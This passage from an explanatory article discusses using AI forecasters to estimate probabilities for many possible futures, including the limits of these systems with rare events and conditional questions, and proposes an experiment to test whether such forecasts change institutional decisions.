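A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, so an institution will usually ask them only about the futures it already considers important. Asking AI forecasters about one more future costs little, so an institution can get an estimate before deciding whether that future deserves attention.

The Centre for Future Generations could, for example, have an AI forecaster estimate the probability of each of the 512 combinations of its nine factors, including those its team discarded. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, they would average about 0.2%, and at most 100 combinations could have a probability of 1% or more. A planner could then reconsider any discarded combination that the forecaster ranked highly.

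Language models overestimated the probability of rare disasters in simulated cities, and a model that never gave a probability below 1% would assign the 512 combinations a total of at least 512%. Scaling the figures down would correct the total but leave any errors in the ranking. Asking about the nine factors in sequence, each time assuming particular outcomes for the earlier ones, would keep the total at 100%, but AI systems have done worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. For now, these forecasts are better used to decide which branches people should discuss than how much to spend on each.

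### Has any decision changed?

None of the surveys, pilots and forecasting systems described here has shown that an institution decided differently because of an AI forecast or scenario. The two OECD staff members described how they might use their scenarios, and RAND produced its 20% estimate for Iran at a magazine's request. In the foresight survey, 22% of AI users expected AI to do a great deal to bring foresight into decision-making over the next five years.

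Claims about older kinds of foresight have a similar weakness. The Centre for Future Generations' *Future-Proofing Europe* says the EU's long-range trend reports anticipated policy shifts, and notes that the 2019 edition highlighted climate change before the European Commission made its Green Deal a priority. But climate change was already prominent in European politics, so the Commission might have done the same without the report.

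Alexander says that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, and making forecasts easier to produce doesn't remove that obstacle. Harford thinks scenario exercises are valuable partly because experts and decision-makers have to work through the possibilities together. He also cites research by Tetlock and colleagues which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. If people change their minds by taking part, a report that a chatbot writes in minutes may affect decisions less than a slow workshop, even if the report covers more futures.

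Researchers could test whether AI forecasts change which futures institutions take seriously by giving similar planning teams the same budget to divide among possible shocks. Some teams would get AI forecasts for many unlikely futures, some would hold a scenario workshop, and some would get neither. Comparing how the teams divided the money would show whether the forecasts affected their choices, without waiting for a shock. Judging forecasts by results can also mislead, because a warning that leads officials to prevent a crisis can look like a false alarm afterwards, and this test would avoid that problem.
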